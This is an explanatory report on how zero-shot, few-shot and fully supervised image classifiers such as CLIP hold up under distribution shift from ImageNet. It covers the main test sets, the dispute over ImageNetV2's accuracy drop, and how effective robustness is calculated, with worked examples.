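# Effective robustness of zero-shot, few-shot and supervised vision models under distribution shift

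## What are zero-shot, few-shot and fully supervised image classifiers?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "whippet". Today's classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. They usually lose accuracy when they classify pictures from a different source than their training pictures. This change of source is called a distribution shift, and a classifier is robust if it loses little accuracy under it. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on the new pictures exceeds what its accuracy on the standard ones would predict. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model that could sort pictures into the categories of ImageNet, the field's standard benchmark, without training on any labelled ImageNet pictures. It lost far less accuracy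 under distribution shift than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy, but this advantage shrank as its developers added labelled ImageNet examples to its training.

### ImageNet and its test images

ImageNet is a collection of photographs arranged by WordNet, a database that groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets. By August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 synsets. Work on classifiers mostly uses a smaller part, the 1,000 categories of a yearly competition, which have stayed the same since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per category), 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images for this part. The organisers did not release the test labels, so the "ImageNet accuracy" in a paper is usually measured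 on the validation set. Some of the distinctions between categories are fine, as 120 of the 1,000 are dog breeds.

To find candidate pictures, the organisers sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines, in English and in translation. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the object. When Russakovsky and colleagues rechecked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The labels are therefore clean, but the dataset includes only pictures that search engines returned for a noun and that a convincing majority of workers accepted.

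A distribution is the whole population of images that a given collection procedure could produce. ImageNet's training and validation images share a distribution because they came from the same procedure. Sketches of the same objects, or photographs of them from unusual viewpoints, come from a different distribution even though the categories match. A distribution shift is natural if the new test set consists of new, unmodified images, and synthetic if the test set was made by altering existing images, for example by adding noise.

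In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on the reference test set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on a test set with the same categories but from a different source. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) avoids both terms because ImageNet is not properly "in" distribution for a model that never trained on it. The objection is reasonable, but the terms are still in common use. In this report, ID accuracy usually means accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, whatever the model trained on.

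The usual metric is top-1 accuracy. A classifier gives each of the 1,000 categories a score, and top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the labelled category gets the highest score. Random guessing would get 0.1%. The competition adopted a more lenient metric, top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring categories.

### Training on labels

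The traditional way to build an ImageNet classifier is to start from random weights and train on all 1.28 million labelled images. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every category. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct category. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Most layers of such a network turn the picture into features, a list of numbers that describes it. The last layer is a linear classifier, which computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the features, using a different set of weights for each category. Because the features are useful for other tasks too, engineers often keep the layers that produce them and replace only the last one. Training a network on a large dataset for such reuse is called pre-training. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes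 pre-training on ImageNet labels as conventional and still widely used.

Class labels like ImageNet's carry limited information. ImageNet has one label for all traffic and street signs, so a network can do well on the dataset while ignoring what distinguishes one sign from another. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) suspect that this is one reason CLIP's features beat those of the best ImageNet model by 14.7 percentage points on a test of German traffic signs.

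### How CLIP turns category names into a classifier

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, without anyone sorting the images into categories. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for captions that contained any of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

The model consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each output a list of numbers (a vector) of the same length. Both start from random weights, and each training step runs as follows:

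1. Draw a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs.
2. Encode every image and every text, and scale each vector to length 1.
3. Compute the similarity of every image with every text, as the product of their vectors. This gives about a billion similarities, of which only 32,768 belong to true pairs.
4. Adjust both encoders so that the similarities of true pairs rise and the others fall.

Write vᵢ for the vector of image i, wⱼ for the vector of text j, and T for a "temperature" that sets how sharply the model separates high similarities from low ones. The loss for image i is then

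−log [ exp(vᵢ·wᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·wⱼ / T) ]

This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the texts of the batch in place of categories. A second term does the same for each text against all the images, and training minimises the average of the two. Radford and colleagues first tried training the model to predict captions word by word. This model learned to recognise ImageNet categories three times more slowly than one trained with a cruder method, which predicted only which words occur in the caption. Matching whole texts to images was four times as efficient as the cruder method.

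After this training, a classifier for any list of categories needs only their names. For ImageNet one writes 1,000 captions of the form "A photo of a goldfish.", runs them through the text encoder and stores the 1,000 vectors. To classify a new picture, one encodes it and picks the category whose vector is most similar. With v for the picture and wₖ for the caption of category k, the probability of that category is

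exp(v·wₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(v·wⱼ / T)

This zero-shot classifier is mathematically a linear classifier, like the last layer of an ordinary network, except that the text encoder produces its weights. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) still gives the same formula and calls the text vectors "class prototypes".

The wording of the captions affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, so the bare name "crane" is ambiguous. Adding the template "A photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over bare names, and averaging the vectors from 80 templates added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all the ImageNet labels. The previous attempt of this kind, in 2017, reached 11.5%. Newer models score much higher than CLIP. The largest one in *Perception Encoder*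 (2025), pre-trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs and then trained further on captioned video, scores 85.4% with no ImageNet labels.

### What "zero-shot" means

A zero-shot classifier has had no labelled examples from the target dataset. In older computer-vision research, the term meant recognising kinds of object that were absent from training, but Radford and colleagues explicitly use it in the broader sense of unseen datasets. CLIP can therefore count as zero-shot on ImageNet even though its training data surely contained ImageNet categories such as goldfish. Its developers included every WordNet synset in their search terms, and ImageNet's categories are WordNet synsets, so they had searched for images of each category by name.

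Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, think the label "zero-shot" is misleading for this reason. They compiled 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including ImageNet, and counted how often each occurs in public collections of image-text pairs. The zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models on a concept rose in proportion to the logarithm of that count, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of data. The trend held for a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. CLIP also does poorly on handwritten digits, a rare concept in its training data. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing there resembling them, and zero-shot CLIP got 88% on the digit dataset MNIST, less than a simple linear classifier that works directly on the pixels.

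This evidence is convincing against the idea that CLIP recognises things it has never seen, but it does not contradict the narrower claim that no ImageNet label entered CLIP's training. However, Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, so labels did guide their design choices.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

Someone with labelled images can use them to adapt a pre-trained model. The method that takes less computation is the linear probe, which leaves the encoder frozen. It fits a linear classifier to the encoder's features for the labelled images, often by logistic regression, which again minimises the cross-entropy loss. A linear probe on CLIP has almost the same form as the zero-shot classifier, but it learns its weights from labelled images instead of getting them from the text encoder. The forms differ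 slightly because, for some of their models, Radford and colleagues fit the probe to features from one step earlier in the network, before the step that makes images and texts comparable.

Fine-tuning continues to train the encoder as well. The mid-sized image encoder in *Perception Encoder* has about 320 million weights and outputs 1,024 numbers per picture, so a probe for 1,000 categories would train roughly one million weights, whereas fine-tuning can change all 320 million as well. Fine-tuning gives higher accuracy on most datasets, but Radford and colleagues preferred probes for their comparisons, partly because fine-tuning can make up for poor features and so hide them. Wortsman and colleagues count the probe as one kind of fine-tuning and call the other kind "end-to-end", but it is clearer to keep the two terms separate.

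### From 0 to 1,280 labels per class

A shot is one labelled training example per class. On ImageNet, a 16-shot classifier uses 16,000 labelled images, and the whole training set amounts to about 1,280 shots. Zero-shot, few-shot and fully supervised classifiers differ in how many shots they use. Radford and colleagues report the accuracies below for the best CLIP model, using a linear probe wherever there are labels.

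| Regime | Labels per class | Labels in total | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| Few-shot | 1 to 128 | 1,000 to 128,000 | level with zero-shot at 16 per class |
| Fully supervised | about 1,280 | 1,281,167 | 85.4% |

The upper limit of "few" is a convention. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) use 1, 5 and about 13 ImageNet images per class and call these regimes "low-shot".

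A few-shot classifier can be less accurate than a zero-shot one. Across 20 datasets, a probe on CLIP's features needed an average of four labelled images per class to match the zero-shot classifier, and on ImageNet it needed 16. Radford and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A caption specifies which concept is meant, while a single photograph of a dog on a sofa could be an example of "dog", "sofa" or "living room". The zero-shot classifier gets information about the categories from their names, whereas the probe discards the names and has to learn the concepts from labelled images alone.

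The axis also does not distinguish labels that adapt a pre-trained model from labels that train a model from scratch. The 16-shot probe on CLIP matches the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50 with one-eightieth of the labels, but only because its encoder had already learned from 400 million captioned images. A network trained from random weights on the same 16,000 images would also count as 16-shot, but findings about one model may not hold for the other.

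Labels used in pre-training also count towards whether a classifier is few-shot. A network trained on all of ImageNet's labels is not a five-shot classifier, even if its last layer is later refitted to five images per class. Singh and colleagues say that such models "violate" the low-shot condition and exclude them from their ImageNet comparisons. They instead use self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for instance by producing matching features for different crops of the same image. These models have still been trained on ImageNet's images, whereas CLIP's zero-shot classifier has not been deliberately exposed to ImageNet's distribution.

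Zero-shot CLIP, the 16-shot probe on CLIP's features and the original ResNet-50 all score about 76% on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP used no ImageNet labels, the probe used 16,000 and ResNet-50 used 1.28 million. If two models score the same on ImageNet but one used fewer ImageNet labels, which does better on other images, and by how much?

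## Which test sets measure distribution shift from ImageNet?

The CLIP study ran its models on seven test sets that other groups had made. All seven use some or all of ImageNet's categories, so researchers can run an ImageNet classifier on them without retraining. ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, makes on average five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the matching ImageNet validation images. The table lists them roughly from most to least like ImageNet.

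| Test set | Images | Categories | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | all 1,000 | New photographs, same procedure |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 video frames, most with about 20 neighbours | 30 broad ones, covering 293 of ImageNet's | Stills from video |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,030 video frames, most with about 20 neighbours | 22 broad ones, covering 229 of ImageNet's | Stills from YouTube |
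| ObjectNet | 18,574 usable, of 50,000 | 113 shared, of 313 | Random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | all 1,000 | Black-and-white drawings |

Only the middle of this order is debatable. ImageNet-trained models do worse on ImageNet-A than on the drawings, even though ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs. A large drop in accuracy therefore does not mean that the pictures look unfamiliar.

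The CLIP study took its method from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which compared 204 ImageNet models. Both papers count seven natural shifts, but their lists differ. Taori, Dave and colleagues counted each video set twice, under two ways of scoring, and treated ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch only in an appendix. An average over "seven natural shifts" therefore covers different results in the two papers.

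### ImageNetV2 and the dispute over its accuracy drop

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether years of tuning models against the same validation images had inflated their scores. They repeated the ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, using Flickr photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. They mixed these with original validation images and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with at least ten workers seeing each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it as an example of its category. Recht and colleagues estimated the distribution of selection frequencies for the original images in each category, then sampled ten new pictures per category to match it.

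Models lost roughly 11 to 14 points on the new pictures, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. The newest models lost slightly less than older ones, though they should have lost the most if tuning against the validation set were to blame. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. To test this, they built two more versions from the same pool of Flickr pictures. Average accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on pictures that at least 70% of workers had accepted, and 2.1 points above it on the ten most widely accepted pictures per category. The labels were correct in all three versions, so changing how the pictures were selected was enough to move accuracy by 14 points.

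Workers accepted the average picture in the version that became the standard ImageNetV2 73% of the time, compared with 71% for the original validation images, so by that measure the new pictures should have been no harder.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the puzzle to the matching step. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of the share of all workers who would accept a picture. Write s for that true share and ŝ for the estimate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each true value given the estimate is

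p(s | ŝ) ∝ p(s) · p(ŝ | s)

The first factor, p(s), depends on the pool the picture came from. Most raw Flickr results are poor examples of their category, so a Flickr picture with a high score probably got lucky votes. ImageNet's pictures had already passed one round of voting, so a high score is more likely to be deserved. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins ten times each from two piles, one of fair coins and one of coins that always land heads. A few of the fair coins will land heads every time and look identical to the rigged ones.

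They also give a simple model of the size of the effect. Suppose the true shares follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a standard curve between 0 and 1, for Flickr pictures, and a Beta(α+1, β) distribution for ImageNet's. After matching on n votes per picture, the new test set has the distribution

n/(n+α+β) · p(ImageNet) + (α+β)/(n+α+β) · p(Flickr)

With α = β = 2 and ten votes, the result is 71% ImageNet and 29% unfiltered Flickr. The Flickr share shrinks with more votes but stays above zero for any finite number of them.

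Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per picture. Workers accepted the original images 85.2% of the time and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7% of the time, whereas the ImageNetV2 images had previously been two points ahead. After correcting for the difference with a statistical model of the true acceptance rates, they estimate that only 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remain unexplained.

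Engstrom and colleagues make a convincing case for the direction of the bias. Workers could not tell which set a picture came from, and the bias also appears in the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected. When Engstrom and colleagues redid the matching with five of those votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise causes the bias. Their estimate of the remaining gap, 3.6 points, is less certain because it depends on the curves they fitted. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about the curves, left 4.6 points. The remaining gap could be even smaller, since neither method accounts for some workers generally accepting more pictures than others.

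The two groups agree that models do worse on pictures that fewer workers accept. People seem less affected, since Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which human accuracy was similar on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The dispute matters more for the size of the drop in accuracy than for comparisons between models, because zero-shot and trained classifiers are tested on the same 10,000 pictures and harder pictures should lower both scores.

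### Video frames

Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, built ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust from two existing video collections. They picked one random frame from each video as the anchor and took up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four expert annotators compared the neighbours with their anchors and discarded about a fifth of the pairs, for instance because the camera had moved too far.

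The pm-0 score is ordinary accuracy on the anchors. The pm-10 score counts an anchor as correct only if the classifier correctly classifies every similar frame within ten frames of it. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores 67.5% on pm-0 and 52.5% on pm-10 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 57.0% and 43.8% for YTBB-Robust.

The CLIP study averages the pm-0 and pm-10 scores, which mixes two kinds of robustness. Pm-0 measures whether a classifier recognises objects in video stills, while the drop from pm-0 to pm-10 measures whether its answer holds when the picture barely changes. Pm-10 is also strict, because a classifier can fail on any of about 20 frames around each anchor. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), which supplied the anchors for YTBB-Robust, scored only the frame at a fixed distance from each anchor. Shankar and colleagues note that the best classifiers lost about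 3% by that measure.

YTBB-Robust is the less reliable of the two sets. Its source, YouTube-BB, gives each frame only one label even if several objects are in view, and annotators had to add missing labels to 834 of the 2,030 anchors. Papers also report different numbers of categories for the set: 22 (Shankar and colleagues), 23 (*Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*) and 24 (Taori and colleagues).

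### ObjectNet

In most photo collections, objects appear upright and in their usual places, and a classifier can exploit this. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints in *ObjectNet* to remove these cues, so a teapot may lie on its side in an unlikely room. Mechanical Turk workers took the pictures with a phone app. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 categories, and that 113 of those categories, with 18,574 images, overlap with ImageNet. ObjectNet's licence forbids training models on any of its images.

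Barbu and colleagues describe the set as easier than ImageNet because most objects are centred and unobstructed, but harder because of the random conditions. They report that performance falls by 40–45% compared with other benchmarks.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that part of this fall comes from the original test procedure. Many scenes contain several objects but have one label, so a classifier that correctly names a neighbouring object is marked wrong. Running the classifiers on the isolated object recovered about 10–15% of the performance loss in the original paper, but Borji still found a drastic drop. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) adds that the dataset has its own biases, because it consists of movable indoor objects that many people own. It contains none of ImageNet's dog breeds, for example.

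### Drawings and other renditions

ImageNet's organisers told their annotators to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." Two of the test sets collect what this rule excluded.

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its makers searched Google Images for "sketch of" and the category name, restricted the results to black and white, and removed irrelevant pictures by hand. When fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies. Researchers class the set as a natural shift, although these altered copies make up a small part of it. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, gets 12% accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with the 56.5% that Recht and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

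Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected ImageNet-R mainly from Flickr, using searches such as "lighthouse cartoon" and terms such as "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked every image. The dataset is limited to 200 categories, partly because some objects, such as radiators, have few renditions, and partly because people can't reliably tell cartoon Norwich terriers from cartoon Norfolk terriers.

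ImageNet-R includes the ImageNet-Sketch drawings for its categories, except for mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a "pirate ship" category that had been collected wrongly. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) also treats ImageNet-Sketch as a subset of ImageNet-R in terms of content. A model that is good at line drawings scores higher on both, so an average over the seven sets partly counts the same ability twice.

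Drawings are rare in ImageNet, but Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Instagram, which some models use for pre-training, has many renditions. CLIP's web images surely do too, and researchers have since built tests meant to be unfamiliar to web-trained models.

### ImageNet-A and adversarial filtering

For the other six sets, people chose the pictures. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, let a classifier take part in the choice. They built ImageNet-A in four steps:

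1. Download pictures for 200 ImageNet categories from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a site for wildlife sightings.
2. Run two ImageNet-trained ResNet-50s on ten crops of each picture. Delete the picture if any crop gets the right answer, or if either network gives the correct category more than 15% confidence.
3. Limit each type of confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, to 15 pictures.
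4. Pick clear, correctly labelled pictures by hand.

The dragonfly class of ImageNet-A began with 81,413 pictures. Keeping only those that the networks misclassified left 8,925, the limit on confusions cut these to 1,452, and 80 were picked by hand. "Natural Adversarial Examples" estimates human accuracy on the finished set at about 90%. A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering gets 2.2%, although ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same categories.

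This procedure creates a kink in the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. On the other test sets, OOD accuracy rises fairly steadily with ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to 0.5%, the accuracy of random guessing. For models stronger than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They therefore fitted two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy.

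The bend matters for CLIP because its best zero-shot classifier matches ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A model with that accuracy is expected to get almost nothing right on ImageNet-A, so nearly everything CLIP gets right counts as an advantage. The comparison is also fragile, because just above the bend a one-point difference in ImageNet accuracy changes the expected ImageNet-A score by eight points.

The filter may also favour models trained on other data. Selecting pictures that a certain model got wrong makes any model with different mistakes look better by comparison, even if it is no better overall. Taori and colleagues conclude more generally that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a specific class of existing models.

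Hendrycks and colleagues found that ImageNet-A is also hard for networks designed quite differently from ResNet-50. The largest vision transformer they tested scored 28%. However, these networks had all trained on ImageNet, so they may share weaknesses that come from its pictures. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet collection of about 21,000 categories added 9.2 points on ImageNet-A, whereas the same kind of pre-training added only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R. This fits the suspicion about the filter, but a simpler explanation is that the larger collection contains more photographs and hardly any renditions. Either way, a large advantage on ImageNet-A alone is weak evidence of general robustness.

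### Matching the categories

Only ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover all 1,000 categories. For the other test sets, researchers have to recompute in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the categories that each test set contains. Otherwise they would compare an easy set of categories with a hard one.

ImageNet-R covers 200 ImageNet categories and leaves out most of the confusable ones, so a model's accuracy on it should be compared with its accuracy on validation images from the same 200 categories. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 92.1% on those images for a ResNet-50, which gets 36.1% on ImageNet-R, a loss of 56 points. Using the model's accuracy on the full validation set, about 76%, would understate the loss as 40 points.

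Researchers usually restrict the network's answers to these 200 categories as well, by ignoring its scores for the other 800 and taking the highest that remains. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does this for both ImageNet-R and the matching validation images, which keeps the two accuracies comparable.

The video sets need a further step because their categories are broader than ImageNet's. Taori and colleagues give each broad category the highest score among the ImageNet categories that belong to it, a method called max-pooling. This works well if ImageNet has many fitting subcategories, but it has almost none for people. The score for "person" in YTBB-Robust is

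score(person) = max[score(baseball player), score(bridegroom), score(scuba diver)]

A woman reading on a sofa fits none of the three, so an ImageNet classifier can fail on her even if it has no weakness in vision. Shankar and colleagues found that fine-tuning ResNet-50 on YouTube-BB frames and categories raised its accuracy on the YTBB-Robust anchors from 57.0% to 91.4%. The same kind of fine-tuning raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Vid-Robust only from 67.5% to 80.8%. Some of the gain comes from adapting to video, but the difference between the sets suggests that poorly matched categories lower accuracy a lot on YTBB-Robust. In Taori and colleagues' fits for standard models, ImageNet accuracy explains only 83% of the variation between models on the YTBB-Robust anchors, compared with 95% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and ObjectNet and nearly 100% on ImageNetV2.

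CLIP can avoid pooling because its text encoder can create a category directly from the word "person". In the CLIP study, using each test set's own category names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets. This benefits users, but the gain comes from better-matched categories, not better recognition under shift. A fair comparison should use pooling for both CLIP and the ImageNet-trained models.

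### Errors in ImageNet's own labels

The original ImageNet validation set has flaws too, although its organisers found few wrong labels when they rechecked it. When Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes, some of its images got no votes from 36 workers, and some of these appear to be mislabelled. More often, a label is correct but incomplete or arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of images contain objects from several categories, and that categories such as "sink", "medicine cabinet" and "pill bottle" tend to appear together. Recht and colleagues add that many categories have no exact definition.

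Such labels may affect zero-shot and trained classifiers differently. If a photograph shows a sink below a medicine cabinet, only one of them counts as correct for top-1 accuracy. A classifier trained on ImageNet's labels can learn which one the annotators tended to choose, but a zero-shot classifier has no examples of their choices. Training on the labels could then raise ImageNet accuracy without improving recognition, and the gain would not carry over to test sets with other annotators. The zero-shot classifier would look more robust partly because its ImageNet score understates what it can recognise.

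## How is effective robustness calculated?

Accuracy under distribution shift is a poor measure of robustness by itself, because some models are better at classifying pictures of every kind. Taori and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard (ID) test set and 75% on the shifted (OOD) one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B scores one point higher on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 for A. ID accuracy is a confounder because it raises OOD accuracy by itself, which hides the effect of other factors.

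Comparing the drops in accuracy does not solve the problem either, because an ordinary model's drop also depends on its ID accuracy. A typical model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet loses about 13 points on ImageNetV2, while one with 90% loses about 8, even though the second model has no special protection against the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy.

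### The testbed and the baseline line

To find out what ordinary models achieve, Taori and colleagues ran their 204 ImageNet models in 213 test settings, which produced about a billion predictions. Most of the settings are synthetic shifts, such as blur or artificial fog at five strengths. The models fall into three groups:

- 78 standard models, which learned only from ImageNet's usual training set and without any measure aimed at robustness. They range from AlexNet to the much newer EfficientNet.
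- 86 models with a robustness intervention, such as training on distorted pictures.
- 30 models that learned from far more data, in one case a billion Instagram pictures.

(These counts add up to 194, ten short of the stated total.)

Only the standard models define the baseline. If each model is a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical one, the dots lie close to a gentle curve. The curve becomes nearly straight after a logit transformation of both accuracies:

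logit(p) = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of a right answer, which are 3 at 75% accuracy and 9 at 90%. Taking the logarithm of these odds stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% is a larger change on this scale than a rise from 50% to 55%.

The r² of a fit is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that ID accuracy explains. The r² is much higher for ImageNetV2 than for the YTBB-Robust anchors, so an effective robustness of one or two points is more meaningful on ImageNetV2.

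The transformation matters even when a linear fit to the raw accuracies has a high r². Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, examined 66 ImageNet models on ImageNetV2. A straight line through the raw accuracies had an r² of 0.988 but missed one model by 4.4 points, which is most of CLIP's advantage on this test set. A probit transformation, which resembles the logit but uses the normal distribution, reduced the largest error to 1 point. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found almost no difference between probit and logit, with r² values of 0.995 and 0.996.

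### Effective and relative robustness

The fitted line has a slope w and an intercept b. Let x be a model's ID accuracy, and let expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which reverses the logit. The OOD accuracy that the line predicts is

β(x) = expit( w · logit(x) + b )

The effective robustness of a model f is the distance between its actual OOD accuracy and this prediction:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

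A typical standard model has a ρ near zero. On the ImageNetV2 line, model A from the example would have a ρ of about +6 and model B about −6, even though B has higher OOD accuracy.

Relative robustness compares a model f′, which has received some intervention, with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f

Taori and colleagues want an intervention to raise both ρ and τ, because either can mislead on its own. An intervention that lowers a model's accuracy on both test sets still raises ρ if OOD accuracy falls by less than the line predicts. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images with tiny changes designed to fool it, did this in their tests on video. They treated accuracy on single frames (pm-0) as ID accuracy and accuracy on the worst nearby frame (pm-10) as OOD accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average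 ρ of +6.7 points, but the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had an average τ of −8.5 points, so on average they were less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

A positive τ alone is also weak evidence, since anything that improves a classifier in general, such as a larger network, tends to raise OOD accuracy too. Few models in the testbed had both a positive ρ and τ, and none had large values of both.

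### A worked example with CLIP

For ImageNetV2, Andreassen and colleagues obtained w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896. Radford and colleagues' best zero-shot CLIP model scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness follows in four steps:

1. The logit of 0.762 is log(0.762 / 0.238) = 1.164.
2. The line gives 0.9225 × 1.164 − 0.4896 = 0.584.
3. Converting back, expit(0.584) = 0.642, so the predicted accuracy is 64.2%.
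4. The effective robustness is 70.1 − 64.2 = +5.9 points.

The same steps apply to the linear probe that Radford and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet's labels:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.2% | 70.1% | 64.2% | +5.9 |
| Fully supervised linear probe on CLIP | 85.4% | 75.9% | 75.8% | +0.1 |

Individual standard models also fall slightly off the line. In Taori and colleagues' results for ImageNetV2, ResNet-50 has a ρ of −0.8 and GoogLeNet has +1.0, so the probe's +0.1 is effectively zero. Zero-shot CLIP is far outside this range. Among testbed models at least as accurate as ResNet-50, the highest ρ was 2.1, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000.

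The probe is still the better classifier on ImageNetV2. If training on labels counts as the intervention, its τ is 75.9 − 70.1 = +5.8 points. However, the line predicts a gain of 11.6 points on ImageNetV2 when ImageNet accuracy rises from 76.2% to 85.4%. The probe loses effective robustness because it gained only half that much.

The highest ρ that a model can reach also depends on its ID accuracy. A model that loses no accuracy under the shift has a ρ of x − β(x), which is 12.0 points at 76.2% on ImageNet, 9.6 at 85.4% and 4.7 at 95%. Zero-shot CLIP, at 76.2%, has a ρ of +5.9 and so closes about half of the usual gap. A model with 95% on ImageNet could match that ρ only by scoring higher under the shift than on ImageNet. This limit makes it harder to compare ρ between models of very different accuracy, but it does not explain the probe's result, because the probe, at 85.4%, could have gained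 9.6 points and gained almost none.

### How random guessing raises effective robustness

Weak models pose a more serious problem. Take an ordinary model that lies exactly on the line, with 76.2% on ImageNet and 64.2% on ImageNetV2, and replace some of its answers with random guesses among the 1,000 categories. The model gets worse on both test sets, yet its effective robustness rises:

| Share of random answers | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted ImageNetV2 | ρ |
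|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.2% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 57.2% | 48.2% | 44.4% | +3.7 |
| 50% | 38.2% | 32.2% | 28.2% | +4.0 |
| 75% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 13.9% | +2.2 |
| 90% | 7.7% | 6.5% | 5.8% | +0.7 |

Random guesses are right 0.1% of the time on either test set, so their accuracy does not drop under the shift. Mixing them into a model's predictions moves the model along a straight path towards 0.1% on both axes. The baseline is straight only on the logit scale. On the ordinary scale it curves below this path, so every mixture lies above the baseline. The effect remains when the distance is measured on the logit scale, where the half-random model lies 0.19 units above the line, compared with 0.27 for zero-shot CLIP.

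The effect also inflates scores that are already positive. If zero-shot CLIP answered half of the questions at random, its effective robustness ρ would rise from 5.9 to 6.9 points, even though its accuracy on ImageNetV2 would halve to 35.1%. Relative robustness would show this drop, because τ would be −35 points.

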